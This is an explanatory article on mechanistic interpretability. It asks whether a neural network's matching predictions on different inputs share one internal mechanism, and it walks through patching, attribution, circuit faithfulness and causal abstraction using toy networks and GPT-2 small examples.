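# Do similar predictions on different inputs come from the same internal mechanism? How the computations behind a neural network's outputs are compared

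## Why equal outputs do not show equal computation

An image classifier can label two photographs of horses "horse" for different reasons. It may respond to the animal in one and, in the other, to a small text tag in the corner naming the picture's source, because such tags appear mostly on pictures of horses in the training data. A test that checks only labels counts both answers as correct. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a classifier that relied on the tag. When they added one to a photograph of a car, the label changed from "car" to "horse". Their classifier was an older kind of image model (a Fisher vector classifier), not a neural network, but the same thing can happen in neural networks, where it is harder to see.

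Similar predictions on different inputs do not show that the same internal mechanism produced them. A mechanism here is the internal causal process by which a network turns an input into an output, described at a stated level of detail. In a linear model, each input feature has a fixed weight and matters in the same way for every input. A neural network is nonlinear, and the features that matter can change from one input to another. Lapuschkin and colleagues show this for a network that recognises ships. The wheelhouse counts most towards the label in some pictures, while the sails or the bow count most in others.

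Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) contrasts it with behavioural evaluation, which looks only at pairs of inputs and outputs. Any finite set of such pairs fits more than one computation.

### What happens in a forward pass

Most work on the question concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer contains a large set of numbers, called weights, that stay fixed once training ends. Running the network on an input is called a forward pass. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and they vary with the input.

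A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. That vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running sum: each later component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Every layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to that position and each earlier one, and then adds a correspondingly weighted mix of information from them. MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) handle each position separately, with two matrix multiplications and a nonlinear function in between. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream h after layer l is

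h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output(l) + MLP output(l)

and the stream at the end is therefore the starting vector plus everything that every head and block added on the way. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI that interpretability researchers have studied more than most, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP block each, which makes 144 heads and 12 blocks.

At the last position, the network multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. If token a's logit is d higher than token b's, then a is e^d times as probable as b, whatever the other logits are. This gap d is called the logit difference, and many experiments in the field use it as their measure.

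In an ordinary transformer, every head and every block runs on every input, so two inputs that use different mechanisms still pass through the same components. They can differ in the content of their activations and in which activations affect the output. Looking at the activations does not show which ones affect the output, so one has to change them and see whether the output changes.

### The indirect object task

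The standard test case for such experiments is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a competent speaker continues with "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, counts it among the most studied in the field. The task is appealing partly because a short procedure solves it: list the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

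Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The measure is deliberately limited to the two names. The right name had an average probability of only 49%, so about half of the probability went to other words, which the logit difference leaves out. It is also unaffected by any component that raises both names' logits equally, which is one reason Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, recommend it over the probability of the right answer.

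A score of 99.3% does not show that GPT-2 small follows the three-step procedure. A network that always output the first name in the sentence would also complete the example with "Mary", but changing the opening to "When John and Mary went to the store" would expose that rule. A set of separate rules, each correct for some of the templates, would be much harder to detect because it could pass every behavioural test built from those templates.

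### Ablation, patching and attribution

Ablation removes a component's contribution and leaves the rest of the network running. If the logit difference collapses, the component mattered. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average output as a kind of constant. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This keeps the grammatical information and removes the information about which name occurs twice. However, a component may never output its average value. For example, if its outputs lie on a circle, their mean is at the centre. Replacing the output with its value on another real input avoids this problem.

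Activation patching does that replacement systematically, in three runs. The clean run uses the ordinary sentence about Mary and John. The corrupted run uses a sentence without the clue. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) changes the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally probable. In the patched run, the network processes the clean sentence again, but with one component's activation swapped for its value from the corrupted run. If the logit difference falls sharply, the output depended on what that component carried. Researchers can also put a clean activation into the corrupted run to test how far that component alone restores the right answer. Many authors call such a swap between inputs an interchange intervention. Researchers can also patch a single connection by changing one component's output only where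 it enters one other component.

The results of both ablation and patching depend on assumptions. Wang and colleagues found that some heads in GPT-2 small take over the function of others only after those others are ablated, so a component can look dispensable even though the network normally uses it. In patching, the choice of corrupted prompt largely determines what the experiment measures. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the prompt swaps in a randomly chosen name, the experiment measures how the network selects the right name over a random one, rather than how it produces the right name at all.

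Patching is also slow. By the count of Hanna and colleagues GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, and testing each one takes its own run. Attribution replaces the test by an estimate, a score for how much each component or connection contributed. For a connection from component u to component v, the usual score is

(z′ − z) · ∇L

where z is u's activation on the clean input, z′ is its activation on the corrupted input, and ∇L says how quickly the loss (here, the logit difference with its sign reversed) changes as v's input changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass, the step that computes gradients, give scores for all connections at once. But the score takes the slope at a single point and extends it in a straight line over the whole distance from z to z′. Where the loss is flat at the clean input and steep further along, the score comes out near zero for a connection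 that matters. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the slope over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, five in their experiments, and the circuits they get this way reproduce the model's behaviour as well as or better than those from the single-slope score.

### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers can draw the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge runs from one component to another if the first one's output is part of the second one's input. Because the residual stream is a sum, a block in layer 2 has a direct edge to a block in layer 5. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers consider responsible for some behaviour. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scores every edge and keeps the ones with the highest scores. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery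 for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the common workflow. Researchers collect a dataset that represents the task, average each edge's score over all the examples, and keep the smallest set of top edges that reproduces enough of the model's behaviour, generally 80% or more.

"Enough of the behaviour" needs a measure, and that measure is faithfulness. The researcher runs the clean prompts, gives every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted run, and sees how much of the full model's performance survives. Hanna and colleagues regard this as the whole justification for studying a circuit in place of the model, since conclusions from an unfaithful circuit may simply be false of the model. The usual formula is

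faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the mean logit difference, G the full model, C the model with only the circuit left working, and ∅ the empty circuit, in which every edge has its corrupted value. Take 4.0 for the full model, −1.0 for the empty circuit and 3.5 for the circuit. The circuit recovers 3.5 − (−1.0) = 4.5 out of a possible 4.0 − (−1.0) = 5.0, and the score is 0.9. The empty circuit in effect runs on the corrupted prompt. With "Sally" in place of the second "John" its logit difference would be near zero, and a prompt that favours "John" takes it below zero, as here.

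A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit, but scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. A circuit with a logit difference of 4.5 would score 1.1. A circuit can score above 1 when it leaves out components that make the right answer less likely, and GPT-2 small has such heads. Such a circuit is better at the task than the model but is a worse description of the model, so Mueller and colleagues use two measures, one that increases with performance and one that penalises any distance from 1.

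More importantly for the question of equal computation, the average hides whether the circuit works on every input. Suppose the circuit reaches the full 4.0 on nine sentences out of ten but does nothing on the tenth, which stays at −1.0. The mean is 3.5 and the faithfulness is 0.9, the same as if the circuit had recovered nine tenths of the behaviour on every sentence. One response is to look for a separate circuit for each input. *Query Circuits* (2025) distinguishes a capability circuit, which is meant to cover a skill, from a query circuit, which is a local explanation, meant to capture how the model answers one particular prompt.

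The nodes of a circuit can be sparse features instead of heads and blocks. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions are the sparse features, and many have a readable meaning, such as "this text is in French". A transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP block's output from its input, so it describes what the block does to an activation, not just what the activation contains. Both are approximations. Mueller and colleagues found the autoencoders' features no better than neurons on the part of their benchmark that tests how well methods locate a given variable in a model.

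### Why the difference matters

High accuracy on tested inputs is weak evidence that a model will handle a new input correctly if that input triggers a different mechanism. Barez and colleagues argue that mechanistic analysis becomes necessary when a safety guarantee must extend beyond the tested inputs, or when someone has to verify that a model lacks a capability, because behavioural tests can only confirm that it has one. They acknowledge that the analysis takes a great deal of computing and researchers' time, and they want it to supplement behavioural tests, not replace them. A mechanism shared across inputs can still be a bad one. A classifier that relies on the source tag applies the same wrong method to every tagged photograph.

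Whether the same output comes from the same mechanism matters in practice when someone edits a model. To change a stored fact, an editor needs to know which weights to alter. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) starts from the subgraph responsible for the behaviour, found with the averaged-slope attribution of Hanna and colleagues. If the model uses a different mechanism to reach the same fact when the question is worded differently, editing the first mechanism can leave the old answer in place. Barez and colleagues warn that even locating a mechanism correctly does not ensure control, in part because other components can compensate for the change.

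Researchers often speak of "the circuit" for a task. Rai, Geva and Yao object that the common workflow can only return a single circuit, because it averages scores as if every example involved the same computation and never checks whether this is true. That one circuit may cover two mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn of the reverse error in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where researchers find two circuits with different edges and infer two mechanisms, although both circuits carry out the same computation. Speaking of "the circuit for indirect object identification" therefore implies both that all such sentences go through one mechanism and that the evidence singles out one set of edges. A high faithfulness score does not establish either claim.

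## What it means for two inputs to use the same mechanism

Whether two sentences go through the same mechanism in GPT-2 small depends on the level of detail at which their computations are compared. The network applies the same weights to every input, so every pair of sentences would count as using the same mechanism if sharing weights were enough, and none would if the activations also had to be identical throughout, since two different sentences never produce that. To distinguish some pairs from others, a definition has to specify first which differences between two runs count and which can be ignored.

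### Choosing a level of detail

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) takes philosophers' work on how biologists decide what counts as one mechanism and applies it to neural networks. Following Machamer and colleagues, Rabiza defines a mechanism as entities (the parts) and activities (what the parts do), organised to produce some phenomenon, plus the conditions under which the mechanism starts and stops. Two runs of a network would then share a mechanism if the same parts did the same things in the same arrangement. The definition doesn't specify how finely to divide a network into parts. Rabiza writes that in practice, explanations stop at parts that a field treats as unproblematic, and that where they stop depends on practical interests.

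In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue against the idea that a network has one correct division into parts. An account of a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity, while a more detailed account explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither account is more mechanistic than the other. They apply the same reasoning to sparse autoencoders, which yield more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's settings. They doubt that there is a unique set of true features to find, though many researchers take this variation as a sign that the true features have not been found yet. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

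Once someone has chosen a level of description, whether two inputs use the same mechanism at that level is a fact about the network, and an experiment can give the wrong answer. The purpose of the comparison often determines the level. For someone editing a stored fact, two inputs that go through the same steps in different layers are different cases. For someone predicting how the model will handle a new sentence, the steps matter more than the layers.

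The best-known scheme of levels comes from vision science. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) points out that a mathematical formula, a piece of the retina and a silicon chip can be alike at the most general level, because all three carry out roughly the same operation on an image. His main example is a cash register. The top level covers what the device computes, which here is addition, and why. The middle level covers how it represents numbers and which algorithm it follows, such as starting with the last digit and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. Marr says that a child adding with pencil and paper may use the same algorithm as the cash register, with completely different hardware.

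Conversely, several algorithms can carry out the same computation. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, gives the example of the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. A digital computer calculates it with a serial procedure, while an optical device uses a laser to calculate it in parallel. Equal outputs therefore show agreement only at the top level, the computation.

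Marr compares different machines, but here the two inputs go through the same machine. Since the hardware is the same, the interesting comparisons are at the levels between the hardware and the overall computation. Marr's 1976 paper includes an extra level there, which specifies the mechanisms, such as adders and memories, that carry out an algorithm. Two inputs can go through the same steps of an algorithm in different parts of the network.

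### A network with two routes

A network small enough to check by hand makes the distinctions concrete. It takes two numbers, a and b, and computes

h1 = ReLU(a), h2 = ReLU(b), y = h1 + h2

and answers "yes" if y is at least 1. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. The table gives the result for four inputs, along with the answer after an ablation that sets h1 or h2 to zero.

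| Input (a, b) | h1 | h2 | y | Answer | Answer with h1 = 0 | Answer with h2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | yes | no | yes |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | yes | no | no |

The first three inputs produce the same answer and the same value of y. But the answer for (2, 0) depends entirely on h1 and the answer for (0, 2) entirely on h2, while the answer for (1, 1) stays the same if either h1 or h2 alone is removed. Whether the three inputs share a mechanism depends on which of four meanings of "same mechanism" we use.

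One meaning is that the same components are active on both inputs. In a transformer every component runs on every input, so "active" has to mean that the component affects the output. By this definition, (2, 0) and (0, 2) share no active components.

Another sense is that the components pass on the same information. At y, the first three inputs all pass on the number 2, so no later part of a larger network could respond to them differently. At h1 they pass on 2, 0 and 1. A component can also matter on two inputs but pass on different information. For example, an attention head might pass on a name in one sentence and the name's position in another. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, stress the difference between information that one can decode from a network's activations and information that the network uses. Language models encode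 some linguistic properties that their training task does not require, so finding the same property in the activations for two inputs is not enough to show that the network uses it on both.

In the third sense, which is Marr's middle level, two inputs use the same mechanism if the network applies the same algorithm to both. The algorithm "add the two and compare with 1" covers every row of the table. But an algorithm is a rule for many inputs, and a single run can fit several algorithms. The run on (2, 0), for example, fits adding, taking the larger number, or ignoring b. To find out whether two inputs share an algorithm, we have to know what the network would have done if some value had been different. The algorithm can also stay the same when the components change, as in circuit studies cited by Hu and colleagues, where it stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes.

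In the strictest sense, two inputs use the same mechanism if the same causal model describes the network on both. A causal model also specifies where in the network each step happens. For example, the algorithm "pass on the one positive number" fits (2, 0) and (0, 2) equally well. To turn it into a causal model, we have to match its one intermediate value to a part of the network. If we match it to h1, the model is correct for (2, 0) but wrong for (0, 2). If we match it to y, the model is correct for both.

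Even the third sense needs a stated level of detail, as Sun and Toneva (2026) found when comparing whole networks in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, and they show that this definition has pathological consequences unless the level of abstraction is fixed. In one test, they wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two use counting to find duplicates. They turned each program into 100 transformers and scored how hard it was to tell two programs' networks apart by their activations, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. Different sorting programs scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting programs scored 0.01 against counting programs. These scores reflect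 that the four sorting programs use the same algorithm in broad terms but differ in detail.

### Two rules that give the same answers

Suppose someone sees only the network's answers and suspects that it uses a different rule, answering "yes" whenever at least one number reaches 1. That rule gives "yes" for (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), just as adding does. The two rules give different answers for (0.6, 0.6). The sum is 1.2, so adding gives "yes", which is the network's answer. Neither number reaches 1, so the other rule gives "no".

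The rules disagree only when both numbers are below 1 and their sum is at least 1. This never happens with whole numbers, so even a test set of a million whole-number pairs would not distinguish the rules. If a and b are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 2, the rules disagree on one input in eight.

Marr used failures in the same way. He wrote that different algorithms tend to break down in very different ways at the limits of their performance. Experiments on human perception convinced him and Tomaso Poggio that the brain did not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, although it was meant to perform the right computation. For this reason, Williams and colleagues want interpretability researchers to make more use of behavioural tests, especially on edge cases. Such a test can rule out an algorithm for the range of inputs as a whole, but it took an ablation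 to show that (2, 0) depends on h1 and (0, 2) on h2.

### Why a similarity score does not sort inputs

With thousands of inputs, the obvious plan is to score how similar each pair is and put similar inputs in one group. For the small network, each input has a contribution vector (h1, h2), which lists what each component adds to y. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine of (2, 0) and (1, 1) is

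(2·1 + 0·1) / (2·√2) ≈ 0.71

and the cosine of (0, 2) and (1, 1) is also 0.71. The cosine of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is 0.

Suppose two inputs count as having the same mechanism if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Then (2, 0) has the same mechanism as (1, 1), and (1, 1) has the same mechanism as (0, 2), but (2, 0) and (0, 2) have different mechanisms. Sameness has to be transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Similarity cannot define sameness because it is not transitive.

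Raising the similarity threshold does not ensure that inputs grouped together use the same mechanism. Contribution vectors can turn from (2, 0) to (0, 2) in ten steps of 9 degrees, with a cosine of about 0.99 between neighbours. Linking every pair with a cosine above 0.98 would put the whole chain in one group, even though its two ends have no component in common. Requiring every pair in a group to pass the threshold prevents this, but the grouping can then be arbitrary. At a threshold of 0.7, for example, (1, 1) could be grouped with either (2, 0) or (0, 2), but not both. Counting shared components instead of measuring angles leads to the same problem, because (1, 1) shares one of its two active components with each of the other vectors, which share none with each other.

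A definition avoids this problem if it assigns each input exactly one mechanism, so that two inputs use the same mechanism when their assignments match. The assignment must then be based on something other than pairwise resemblance, and most candidates rely on interventions.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention is the same swap used in activation patching. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes it as running the network on one input, the base, while setting some of its internal variables to the values they would have on another input, the source. The network then computes everything downstream using the swapped values.

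The inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) each get a "yes" on their own. If (2, 0) is the base, (0, 2) is the source and h1 is the variable, the swap replaces the base's h1 with the source's value, 0. The base's h2 is also 0, so y = 0 + 0 = 0 and the answer becomes "no". Swapping y instead changes nothing, because y is 2 in both runs.

When replacing the base's value with the source's leaves the output unchanged, the two values are interchangeable in all later computation, as far as we can tell from the output. Swapping y proves that the two inputs are interchangeable from y onwards, but not how each arrived at 2. In this case they did so through different components, which we can discover only by swapping earlier variables.

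The output can also be too coarse to show a difference. Moving h1 from (1, 1) into (2, 0) lowers y from 2 to 1, but the answer is still "yes". Moving h1 or h2 between (1, 1) and either of the other inputs, in either direction, never changes the answer, but moving them between (2, 0) and (0, 2) can. Interchangeability judged by the answer is therefore not transitive, and neither is similarity judged by the cosine.

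### Causal abstraction

A swap is more informative when we can compare its result with a prediction. Causal abstraction, a formal relation between a network and a simpler account of it, supplies that prediction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the relation for deterministic systems such as neural networks.

A causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a function for each variable that computes it from the others. A neural network fits this description, with activations as variables, and so does an algorithm on paper. An intervention overrides a variable's function with a constant. To connect the network L to the simple model H, one needs an alignment. It gives every variable of H its own set of network variables, without overlaps, and a rule for reading the value of the H variable off that set. It ignores whatever network variables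 remain. H is then an exact abstraction of L if

τ(L_i) = H_ω(i)

for every intervention i on the network that the alignment can translate. Here L_i stands for all the values in the network after the intervention, and τ reads off the corresponding values of H. The translated intervention is ω(i), and H_ω(i) stands for the values of H after it. Intervening on the network and then translating has to give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the simple model.

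Researchers can't try every intervention on a large network, so they usually test a sample of interchange interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network and the simple model give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the abstraction exact at 100% accuracy and approximate below that, with the accuracy indicating the degree of approximation. Geiger and colleagues note that if the base and the source are always the same input, the measure reduces to ordinary input-output accuracy. It therefore adds to behavioural testing only when the base and the source differ.

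The two rules for the small network show how much that can add. The adding model has two intermediate variables, equal to h1 and h2. The two in the "either" model record whether h1 reaches 1 and whether h2 does. Both rules give "yes" for the inputs (2, 0.6) and (0.6, 2), so behaviour on these inputs cannot separate them. Moving h1 from (0.6, 2) into (2, 0.6) creates the case (0.6, 0.6). The network then computes 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and outputs "yes", but the "either" model predicts "no". The swap therefore shows that the "either" model is wrong, even though it gave the right answer on both original inputs.

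Swaps do not distinguish the two models when the inputs are whole numbers, because exchanging whole numbers yields whole numbers again, and both models reach 100% accuracy. On these inputs, "either number reaching 1" is a coarser version of adding, which merges 1, 2, 3 and so on into a single value, "at least 1". Both descriptions are correct, at different levels of detail, and only fractions make one of them false.

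Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that interchange accuracy measures only outputs and does not directly check whether the internal steps match. For example, we could describe the small network by a model whose first intermediate variable is the original number a, including negative values, and which applies the ReLU function later. If we align that variable with h1, every swap gives the predicted output, because −1 and −3 both end up contributing nothing. But h1 is 0 for both numbers, so it does not hold the original number as the model implies. Palumbo and colleagues therefore also require that the values read off the network after each step equal the values in the interpretation, up to a stated error rate. They check this for each step separately and for the whole computation so far, because small errors in single steps can add up.

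Other simple models may pass the same tests. Hu and colleagues warn that the same intervention effect can be consistent with several accounts of what a component does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports several algorithms that align with the same network.

### When a model fits only some of the inputs

In real networks, a simple model's accuracy on swaps is often well below 100%, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't show where the model fails. If a and b are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the "either" model gets 87.5% of swaps right. The swaps it gets wrong are exactly those where the two numbers being added are both below 1 but add up to 1 or more. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that an account that succeeds on 70% of swaps could be mostly right or completely misleading. They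 therefore let different simple models cover different inputs.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. They compared candidate models that differed in which quantities a given layer holds, such as X + Y as a single quantity or Z on its own. Such a quantity rarely sits in one component, so they searched for a set of directions in the residual stream that carries it and swapped only the part of the activation along those directions. Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately. At layer 11, only the candidate in which the layer holds the total fitted. In the layers between, no informative model was right about all inputs.

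Inputs are assigned to models using one graph per model, with the 1,000 possible inputs as nodes. An edge has weight 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether none, one or both of the swaps between its two inputs (one in each direction) come out as the model predicts. A greedy search looks for the largest group of inputs whose average edge weight meets a chosen standard, assigns that group to the model, and repeats with the remaining inputs. Every input ends up with one model, so having the same model is transitive, although the order of the greedy search decides the borderline cases.

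Pîslar and colleagues assign leftover inputs to what they call the trivial model, which computes the whole answer in one step. This model is never wrong but explains nothing, much like a description of the small network that includes only y. They measure an explanation's strength by the share of inputs that an informative model covers. On a second task, with 64 logical formulas, single models covered half of the inputs or less when they had to be right about every swap, while combinations of models covered 75% in one case and 88% in another. When 80% accuracy was enough, single models covered all the inputs, so combining them added nothing. The number of models that seem necessary therefore depends partly on how much error one tolerates.

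Inputs in different groups of such a partition may still use the same mechanism in the ordinary sense, because the candidate models describe stages of one calculation. The network may have already added X and Y by layer 7 for one input, but only add them a layer or two later for another.

### An algorithm with a branch

Many programs contain an if-then step, such as "if the first number is larger, output the first; otherwise, output the second." The inputs (5, 3) and (3, 5) follow different branches of this algorithm, and it is not obvious whether the two branches count as one mechanism or two.

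Geiger and colleagues have a small network that seems to fit. For positive numbers x1 and x2 it computes

Y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), Y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), Y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

and outputs (Y1 + Y2 + Y3)/2, which is always the larger number. For (5, 3) that is (2 + 0 + 8)/2 = 5, and for (3, 5) it is (0 + 2 + 8)/2 = 5. Only one of Y1 and Y2 is ever positive, and which one it is shows which number is larger. They ignore Y3, merge Y1 and Y2 into one variable that records only this fact, and present the resulting if-then rule as an abstraction of the network.

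The if-then rule gives the right output for every ordinary input, but it fails when Y1 and Y2 are swapped in from another input. With (5, 3) as the base and (3, 5) as the source, the branch variable indicates that the second number is larger, so the rule predicts 3. The network outputs (0 + 2 + 8)/2 = 5. With (1, 7) as the source, it outputs (0 + 6 + 8)/2 = 7, a number that does not occur in the base. For both (5, 3) and (3, 5), the network adds half of the difference between the numbers to half of their sum, rather than choosing one of them. By the definition of causal abstraction, the if-then rule therefore fails under interventions on Y1 and Y2, even though the pattern of active components looks like a branch.

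A network with a real branch behaves differently. Let s be 1 if x1 is at least x2 and 0 otherwise, and let the output be s·x1 + (1 − s)·x2. If we run the network on (5, 3) but set s to 0, its value on (3, 5), the output becomes 3, as the if-then rule predicts. The two inputs share an algorithm and a causal model, but they differ in the value of s and in whether x1 or x2 reaches the output. We can reasonably call this one mechanism with two branches, provided we say what the switch is.

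Without that condition, "same causal model" would become trivial again, because one can join any two mechanisms with an if-then step and call the result one model. The combined models of Pîslar and colleagues have this form, since they apply one set of functions to one group of inputs and another set to another group. But the researchers divide the inputs without claiming that the network contains a switch. If an experimenter can find a variable inside the network and send an input down the other branch by swapping its value, we have good reason to call the whole a single algorithm. Otherwise, the network may still be using two mechanisms that serve different inputs.

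### Two routes at once

Both routes in the two-route network run on every input, and only their strengths vary. A single experiment on such a system can easily be misleading. On (1, 1), the answer stays "yes" when either h1 or h2 is zeroed alone, but changes to "no" when both are zeroed. Someone who zeroed only one of them might conclude that it did nothing.

Neuroscientists have met the same situation in mice. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on a brain region that prepares movements and exists in both hemispheres. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the animal's waiting period ended. The two results together, but neither alone, pointed to partly redundant modules that could each restore the other. Unlike in the small network, the rest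 of the system can react to the damage, as some heads in GPT-2 small do when others are ablated. Hu and colleagues note that the amount of such self-repair varies from input to input. An ablation can therefore have different effects on two inputs even if the undisturbed network treats them alike.

How inputs are grouped in such a network depends on the measure. For example, (1.9, 0.1), (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) all give y = 2. Zeroing h1 changes the answer for the first two but not for the third, so ablation groups the first two together. Comparing contribution vectors groups the last two instead, because (1.1, 0.9) has a cosine of 0.98 with (0.9, 1.1) and only 0.81 with (1.9, 0.1). The ablation grouping depends on the decision threshold. If the network answered "yes" from 0.5 upwards instead of from 1, zeroing either component alone would not change the answer for (1.1, 0.9) or (0.9, 1.1),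 so ablation would group those two together, although h1, h2 and y would be the same as before.

All three inputs go through the same addition, so they share one mechanism at the level of the algorithm. At the level of components, the mixture of the two routes changes gradually from input to input. It is therefore more accurate to give the strength of each route and say which ablations change the answer at which threshold than to label each input "route one" or "route two".

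## Comparing the circuits of single inputs

In the two-route network, you can calculate by hand how much each route contributes to an answer. But even a small language model has hundreds of attention heads and MLP blocks and several hundred thousand neurons. To compare two of its predictions, researchers estimate which parts mattered for each one, keep the most important parts as a circuit, and count how many parts the two circuits share. That count depends on the estimation method as well as the model.

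### From one prompt to a circuit

One widely used estimate is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), the averaged-slope method of Hanna and colleagues. They used it to score connections, but it works the same way for whole components or single neurons. Li and Subramani apply it to one prompt at a time in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

One of the clean prompts is "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to", which a model should complete with "Frodo". The corrupted prompt swaps the roles of the two names, so the right answer becomes "Bilbo". The experimenter records each component's output as a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one.

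Next come five blends of the two prompts. Nobody can average two words, but one can average the vectors that the model looks up for them, provided the prompts have the same length and their tokens line up. The model runs on each blend, and a backward pass gives the slope at that point, which is how fast the log-probability of the right answer changes as the component's output changes. The component's score is

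score = (a′ − a) · (average slope over the five blends)

summed over all token positions. The components with the highest scores form the circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 234 components, a circuit of the top 10% has 24 of them.

Averaging slopes can bring the score closer to the true effect. Suppose a component's output h is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the measured quantity is the smaller of h and 1. Patching in the corrupted value lowers this quantity from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. The slope at h = 2 is zero, so the single-slope score is also zero. The five blends used by Hanna and colleagues fall at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, where the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, 0.4, by the change in h, −2, gives a score of −0.8. Li and Subramani start from the corrupted end (0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6) and would get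 −1.2. With more blends, both versions approach −1.

Averaging slopes also lets researchers use a measure that suits every task, which is how far the model's output probabilities move from those of the undisturbed run. This distance and its slope are both zero at the clean prompt, so a single slope taken there scores every component zero.

EAP-IG scores are still rough estimates of the results of real patching. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found a correlation above 0.8 between the two, but the errors were not consistently smaller than those of the single-slope method. The improvement was mostly among the 50 or so most important connections. For indirect object identification, with the logit difference as the measure, the EAP-IG circuits still levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patching soon passed 0.8.

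For circuits made of connections, two researchers can also start from the same scores and end up with different circuits if they select connections differently. If a researcher keeps only the highest-scoring connections, the circuit can include one whose starting component receives nothing from the rest of the circuit. Such a connection carries only corrupted information, and Hanna and colleagues remove it. On subject–verb agreement, this removal left nothing of the single-slope circuits with 100 and 200 connections. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that a selection rule that keeps the circuit connected made circuits more faithful under both attribution methods tested.

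### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching (RelP), which keeps the activation difference but replaces the slope. The model computes its output as usual, but in the backward pass the method treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights, the scale factor in the normalisation steps, and the ratio of each activation function's output to its input.

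The ratio rule is another answer to the flat-slope problem. The MLP blocks of many current models use a function called SiLU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. At an input of −1.28, the output is −0.28 and the curve is flat. If the input on the other prompt is 0, the output there is also 0, a change of 0.28. Using the slope gives a predicted change of 0. The ratio rule instead multiplies the change in input, 1.28, by the ratio of output to input, −0.28 / −1.28 ≈ 0.22, which gives the correct change of 0.28. The result is exact only because the input on the other prompt is 0.

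Relevance patching also halves the credit given to each factor in a product. If a network multiplies 3 by 2, value times slope credits each factor with 6, for a total of 12, which is twice the output. Halving both credits brings the total to 6.

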